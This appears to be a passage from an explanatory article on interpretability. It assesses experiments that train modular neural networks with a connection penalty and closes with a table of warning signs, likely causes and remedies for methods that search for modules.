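The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. The researchers removed connections from the CIFAR-10 classifiers until only those needed to recognise each class remained. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the modular network. The penalty applied to a very small share of the network's 271,424 parameters, so deleting those connections can't directly account for the difference. Golechha and colleagues also argue that modular layers have room for fewer features, which should make them easier to search. This is true if each feature must stay inside one group, but that restriction also limits what the layer can represent.

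#### What this implies about ordinary networks

The experiments show that networks can do some tasks with almost no connections between certain groups of neurons. They do not show that ordinary training produces such groups, because the researchers chose the groups and used a penalty to enforce them. They also do not rule out specialised modules in ordinary networks, since those modules might involve different neurons, or directions instead of neurons.

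The penalty also acted on individual weight matrices. In a language model, groups that are separate in one matrix can still exchange information through attention and later layers. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that separate connections lead to separate functions only if longer paths through the network also stay within the boundaries. Golechha and colleagues describe how to match groups across several matrices, which would be a better test. They also suspect they looked for specialisation at the wrong level of detail.

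These networks could still serve as controls, since a method that clusters connections should be able to recover the groups. They are less suitable for testing methods that look for functions, because the groups may not differ in function.

### Signs that something has gone wrong

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| High score, but each unit in a module can replace the others | Duplicate units, often due to dropout | Merge near-copies and measure again |
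| An untrained network scores just as well | Architecture or starting weights | Count only the difference from untrained networks |
| Near-perfect score with one tiny module | A few almost disconnected units | Set those units aside and repeat the search |
| Modules vanish on new data | Correlated inputs or too few samples | Use more varied data and measure by intervention |
| Each search gives different modules | Many partitions with similar scores | Keep only groupings that recur |
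| Removing a module changes nothing | Another module acts as a backup | Remove several modules together |
| Removing any module harms every task | Shared units, or unnatural replacement values | Try directions as units and values from other inputs |
| Separate connections, but no separate functions | Information travels by other routes | Measure effects across the whole network |
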